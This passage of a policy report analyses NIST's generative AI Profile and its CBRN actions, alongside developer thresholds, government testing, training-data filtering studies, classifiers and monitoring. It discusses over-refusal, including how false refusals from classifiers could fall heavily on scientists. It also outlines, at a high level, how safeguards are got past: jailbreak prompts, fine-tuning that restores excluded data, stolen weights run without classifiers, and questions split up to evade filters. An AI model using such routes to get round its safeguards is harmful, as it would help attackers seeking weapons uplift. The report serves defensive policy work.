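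The draft is also narrower than the Profile because it applies only to the large "dual-use foundation models" defined in President Biden's order, though the institute acknowledges that people could also misuse smaller, specialized models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted in its comments on the first draft that not all biological AI models meet the definition. NIST's most detailed guidance on misuse therefore doesn't cover many of the design tools that concerned it.

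NIST does not appear to have finished this guide. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, in a copy from December 2025, listed the end of the comment period in March 2025 as the latest step, and no final version seems to have followed by December 2026. Five days after the draft's release, President Trump revoked the executive order it partly relied on, which may have contributed to the delay.

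### How OpenAI and Anthropic have decided

The largest developers have had to make these decisions without a numerical threshold from NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic both define their capability thresholds in words. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and these models need stronger safeguards before release.

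In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer to complete tasks, and treated it as High. OpenAI called this classification a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic had reasoned similarly two months earlier. It applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its CBRN threshold, though it had not determined that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models.

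Both companies in effect followed the third rule in the invented case, under which uncertainty leads to more protection. The rule is sensible when the burden of safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. It is also easier to follow when it requires a company to add safeguards. A company might demand much stronger evidence if crossing the threshold meant canceling a profitable product.

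Anthropic now divides chemical and biological capabilities into two levels: CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic has had stricter safeguards against CB-1 help on its leading models since Opus 4. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

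These two statements can both be true, because a model may help a skilled team considerably without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. But the conclusion depends on how Anthropic interprets its own threshold, and another expert could draw a different conclusion from the same results. A verbal threshold lets a developer weigh many kinds of evidence together, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether the company applied the same standard to its last model.

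### Testing by the government

Government testing could make these judgments more independent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that succeeded the AI Safety Institute, evaluates models from several leading companies before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so on May 5, 2026. The government also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

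CAISI oversees a task force from several agencies that tests for risks to national security. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so its focus includes only the chemical and biological parts of CBRN. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that companies may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not interfere with the tests.

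The arrangement follows two of the Profile's suggestions, since the testers work outside the company and some have national security experience. Some testers may also have access to confidential information about attackers, so they can judge whether a capability matters in a way most academics cannot.

When the administration announced the new agreements, it did not disclose their details or say what controls, if any, would follow a bad test result. CAISI has not published a limit for CBRN uplift, if it has one. A company outside these agreements therefore cannot use the government's standard to judge its own model, and has to go back to the Profile and choose its own threshold.

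## Suggested actions on training data, safeguards and monitoring

Besides testing a model, a developer can change what it learns, limit what it answers and watch how people use it. NIST tags actions of all three kinds as relevant to CBRN, but several of the most useful safeguards lack the tag. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well some of these actions work, so developers now have better evidence than NIST had.

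### Hazardous information in training data

A language model learns from text, so a model trained without hazardous text should contain less information about the hazard. Three of the 31 actions tagged for CBRN rely on this idea, down from four in the April draft.

| April draft | Final text | Effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.2-005: policies to ensure that training data exclude CBRN information | No equivalent | Weaker |
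| MP-4.1-009: data policies that address disclosure "by removing CBRN information from training data" | MP-4.1-005: data policies that consider "disclosure of inappropriate CBRN information" | Weaker |
| MS-2.6-002: assess levels of CBRN information in training data | MS-2.6-002: assess its "existence or levels" | Almost unchanged |
| MG-3.1-007: review training data for CBRN information | MG-3.1-004: take "reasonable measures" to review the data and, "where appropriate", remove the information | Stronger |

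In April, NIST also marked some groups of actions as "foundational", meaning organizations should treat them as a minimum. These groups included all four training-data actions but not an action on filtering a model's output for CBRN content. NIST dropped the marking in July, so removing CBRN information remained an option but was no longer part of a recommended minimum.

The looser wording is easier to comply with, because no developer can guarantee that a training set of trillions of words contains no CBRN information, especially if the term covers facts from medical textbooks. But NIST doesn't say which information is "inappropriate" or when removal is "appropriate". A developer that deleted every paper on dangerous viruses and one that deleted nothing could both claim to have followed MG-3.1-004.

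Even a developer that knows what it wants to remove will lose some harmless material. Suppose a training set has a billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. A filter that catches 95 percent of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would remove 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones. The harmless documents lost would be only 1 percent of the training set, but many would probably be about legitimate biology and chemistry, because those look most like the hazardous ones.

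NIST's placement of the training-data actions is also odd, because the developer has to carry them out before training. A company that buys a finished model usually can't inspect its training data, and deleting a document after training doesn't remove what the model learned from it. Yet MG-3.1-004 is in a group about third-party resources, and NIST doesn't list "AI Development" among the kinds of work for any of the three actions.

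### The objection that data is only one stage

In June 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected that the four draft actions on training data covered "only one risk vector". It asked NIST to add actions for training itself, deployment and the period after deployment.

The objection was somewhat overstated, because NIST's April draft had also tagged actions on filtering output (MG-2.2-005) and handling queries about weapons (MS-2.6-010) for CBRN. But the draft's actions on acceptable use, adapting models to new domains and monitoring after release had no CBRN tag. NIST added the tag to all three in July, which addressed part of the criticism.

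The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also doubted that leaving out data would provide lasting protection once a developer published a model's weights. It cited Evo, an early version of the genome models that researchers later used to design phages. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, from its training data. The center said that less than a month after the release, someone had trained Evo further on the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

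Those viruses are not known to cause disease, and researchers use them in gene therapy, so the example doesn't show that anyone gained a dangerous capability. It does show that other people can put back a type of data that the developer deliberately left out. The center acknowledged that they need access to suitable data. Exclusion should therefore protect better when the missing data are scarce than when anyone can download them.

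### Experiments on filtering training data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how long this protection lasts. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents and then a classifier to select which to remove. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

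The most heavily filtered models scored close to random guessing on tests of hazardous biology, and the researchers found no notable loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Filtering held up through more than ten times as much of this text as existing safeguards that developers add after training.

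This partly answers the center's doubt. Filtering made the knowledge harder to restore, though a well-resourced group might still manage it. The filtered models could still use hazardous information given in a prompt, so filtering would be less effective for a model that can search the web. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned.

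Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove CBRN information from the training data and trained new models. Accuracy on a multiple-choice CBRN test fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, while performance on ordinary tasks did not fall significantly.

Anthropic described this as a 33 percent reduction relative to random guessing. Guessing would score 25 percent, and filtering cut the model's margin above that from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the result is weak evidence about filtering a model that outperforms most virologists.

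Neither study gives much reason to fear that filtering will damage a model's general performance. But general tests contain few questions about vaccine design or diagnosing rare infections, where the loss is likely to be greatest. A developer that wants to know how much ability its model loses to filtering should also test it on questions from people who work in those fields.

Both studies measured knowledge rather than uplift, though a model that scores near chance on hazardous biology questions probably gives a novice little help in that area.

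### Rules for use and dangerous questions

A developer that leaves hazardous knowledge in a model can still restrict how people use the model. NIST suggests setting clear acceptable-use policies that address illegal uses (GV-1.4-002), identifying and documenting foreseeable illegal uses (MP-1.1-004), and asking outside groups which uses they find unacceptable (GV-1.3-004).

A policy against illegal use gives the company grounds to close an account and helps reviewers know what to look for in conversations, though it will not stop someone who is planning a murder. Its focus on illegality is a weakness because it is usually legal to ask how a virus spreads or why an experiment failed. A person could learn a great deal from such questions before doing anything the policy would clearly cover.

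Under MS-2.6-006, an organization verifies that its system "properly" handles queries that could lead to harmful uses, including weapons creation. Proper handling depends on the criteria the organization sets under GV-3.2-003 for which queries the system should refuse. That action has only the "Human-AI Configuration" tag, which mainly concerns how people relate to AI systems, for example by trusting them too much. A developer that reads only the CBRN actions would therefore miss the step of deciding what its system should refuse before checking its refusals.

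Such criteria are hard to write because the same question can come from a student, a doctor or an attacker. A developer could permit textbook explanations and refuse step-by-step help with the most dangerous agents. It could also offer more detailed help to researchers whose identity and employer it has checked. NIST does not discuss either approach under these actions.

In MS-2.6-007, NIST suggests checking regularly for ways around the safety measures. A safeguard that works at release may fail later, when users have found its weaknesses or the developer has updated the model. NIST does not say how often to repeat the checks or what failure rate would be too high.

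NIST also weakened its advice on model outputs. In April, MG-2.2-005 began "Filter GAI output" and covered CBRN-related content. In July, NIST changed this to "due diligence to analyze GAI output". A filter can stop an answer before the user sees it, whereas an analysis may come weeks later. Under MG-2.2-001, organizations also compare outputs with their own guidelines and risk tolerance, but this review does not block outputs either.

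### What classifiers can add

Many developers now use classifiers for filtering. An input classifier examines what the user writes, and an output classifier examines the answer as the model produces it. If either detects something dangerous, the system can block the exchange. Because the classifiers are separate from the model, a developer can improve them without retraining the model.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Anthropic. They wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical weapons, and used a language model to turn the rules into many example conversations. They then trained the classifiers on those examples. When the rules change, a developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

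The researchers tested the system with 10,000 artificial prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Developers cannot rely on classifiers alone, however, because determined testers have still found ways past them.

The classifiers increased the refusal rate on real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. If the estimate is right, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them.

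The average can also hide a serious problem for one group. Suppose 1 percent of conversations are about advanced biology or chemistry, and all the extra refusals fall on them. The system would then refuse 38 percent of those conversations, even though the overall refusal rate rose by less than half a percentage point. Developers should therefore measure false refusals separately for scientists, who are among those with the most to gain from these models.

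False refusals seem to have become less common. In January 2026, Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a newer system refused only 0.05 percent of real conversations and was far cheaper to run. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its figure doesn't show whether some users were refused more often than others. But the results weaken the argument that effective filters must make a model much less useful.

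Filtering with classifiers can protect a model that people use through the developer's service, and it leaves the model's knowledge available for legitimate work. It offers little protection once someone has a copy of the model, because that person can run it without the classifiers. Removing training data protects every copy, including a stolen one, but it also withholds the knowledge from legitimate users. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has a much stronger reason to filter the training data.

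### New uses and monitoring after release

A company may use a model that was safe in its original setting for something the developer never tested. In MP-4.1-008, NIST suggests reassessing the risks when an organization adapts a model to a new domain. For example, a company might turn a general chatbot into an assistant for a biotechnology laboratory by connecting it to scientific databases and relaxing its refusals. The original tests would provide little evidence of how much the new assistant could help someone with harmful aims.

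NIST added a second suggestion to this action in July, a warning system that detects when people use a model in a new domain. If a shop's customer service chatbot began to receive long questions about growing cells, the shop would probably want to know. The system could also flag an honest employee who has found a new use for the software, so an alert is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove misuse.

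MG-4.1-002 is the main CBRN action on monitoring after release. NIST suggests that organizations set up monitoring procedures and evaluate how well they work, "particularly for potential confabulation, CBRN, or cyber risks". The April version didn't mention any of these risks.

If someone asks twenty questions over a month and each looks like ordinary coursework, a filter that examines one exchange at a time could miss the connection. Monitoring can reveal the pattern, but only if the developer keeps conversations and links them to an account, which reduces users' privacy. NIST doesn't explain how to balance monitoring against privacy, and a company that runs another developer's model may not know which of them is responsible for monitoring.

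If monitoring shows that a model performs outside the organization's limits, MG-3.2-009 suggests retraining it or taking it out of service. This works for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for one with published weights.

### Safeguards without the CBRN tag

Several actions that would reduce CBRN risk do not have the CBRN tag.

| Action | Measure | Tags in the Profile | Relevance to CBRN |
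|---|---|---|---|
| MG-3.2-005 | Content filters | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content; three other tags, for abusive content, bias and information integrity | Can block dangerous answers |
| MS-2.7-008 | Checks that fine-tuning does not weaken safeguards | Information Integrity; Information Security; Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Further training can weaken refusals |
| MS-2.7-001 | Security measures, including against theft of model weights | Data Privacy; Information Integrity; Information Security; Value Chain and Component Integration | A thief can run the model without classifiers |
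| MG-1.3-001 | Staged release | Information Security | Limits access while the developer learns about the risk |
| MG-4.3-001 | Reviews after incidents | Information Security | Shows whether the response worked |
| MG-4.3-002 | Records of errors, near-misses and harm | Confabulation; Information Integrity | Preserves evidence about attempted misuse |
| MG-4.3-003 | Incident reports that the law requires | Information Security; Data Privacy | Informs the authorities |

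A company that followed only the Profile's actions tagged for CBRN would write a use policy, check how its system handles dangerous queries, look for ways around its safety measures and monitor the system after release. The tagged actions don't include installing a content filter or protecting the model's weights, so the company would be checking safeguards that nothing on its list clearly calls for building.

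The closest exception is the second half of MG-3.1-004, where NIST suggests preventing or flagging outputs that reproduce particular training data. Its examples are plagiarized, trademarked, patented, licensed and trade secret material, so few readers would take it as advice about weapons.

The gap widened after NIST's April draft, which had a CBRN tag on MG-2.2-009, an action about using red-teaming, authentication and other security measures to protect data and models. NIST left that action out of the final Manage 2.2 list and did not add the tag to the broader security action, MS-2.7-001.

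NIST could reply that the tags are only guides, since it describes them as links between actions and relevant risks and tells organizations to decide for themselves which actions apply. A company that read all 212 actions would find every measure in the table. The safeguards also work regardless of how they are tagged. A company that secures its model weights to protect trade secrets also makes them harder for a terrorist to steal.

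That reply is somewhat persuasive, and the tags suggest that NIST did not apply them very strictly. GV-1.4-002, for example, is tagged for "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks. But NIST wrote in the April draft that it planned to put the final document on a website where organizations could search for actions by keyword and risk. Someone searching it for CBRN would reasonably expect to find the main safeguards.

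The tags may also affect how much a company spends on a measure. A company that sees stolen weights only as a loss of valuable property might accept a risk that it would reject if it also considered what a thief could do with the model.

NIST made the connection more clearly in NIST AI 800-1, its separate draft guide on misuse, including for CBRN weapons. According to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, the first draft's examples of safeguards included filtering training data, limiting access to a model's capabilities and preventing theft. NIST could have added the CBRN tag to the matching actions in the Profile without writing new advice.

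Until NIST revises the tags, a company can search for the CBRN, "Information Security" and "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" tags together. This finds every action in the table except MG-4.3-002, on recording errors and near-misses. That omission matters because successful CBRN attacks are so rare that a developer will learn mostly from failed attempts, such as a series of suspicious questions that its classifier blocked.
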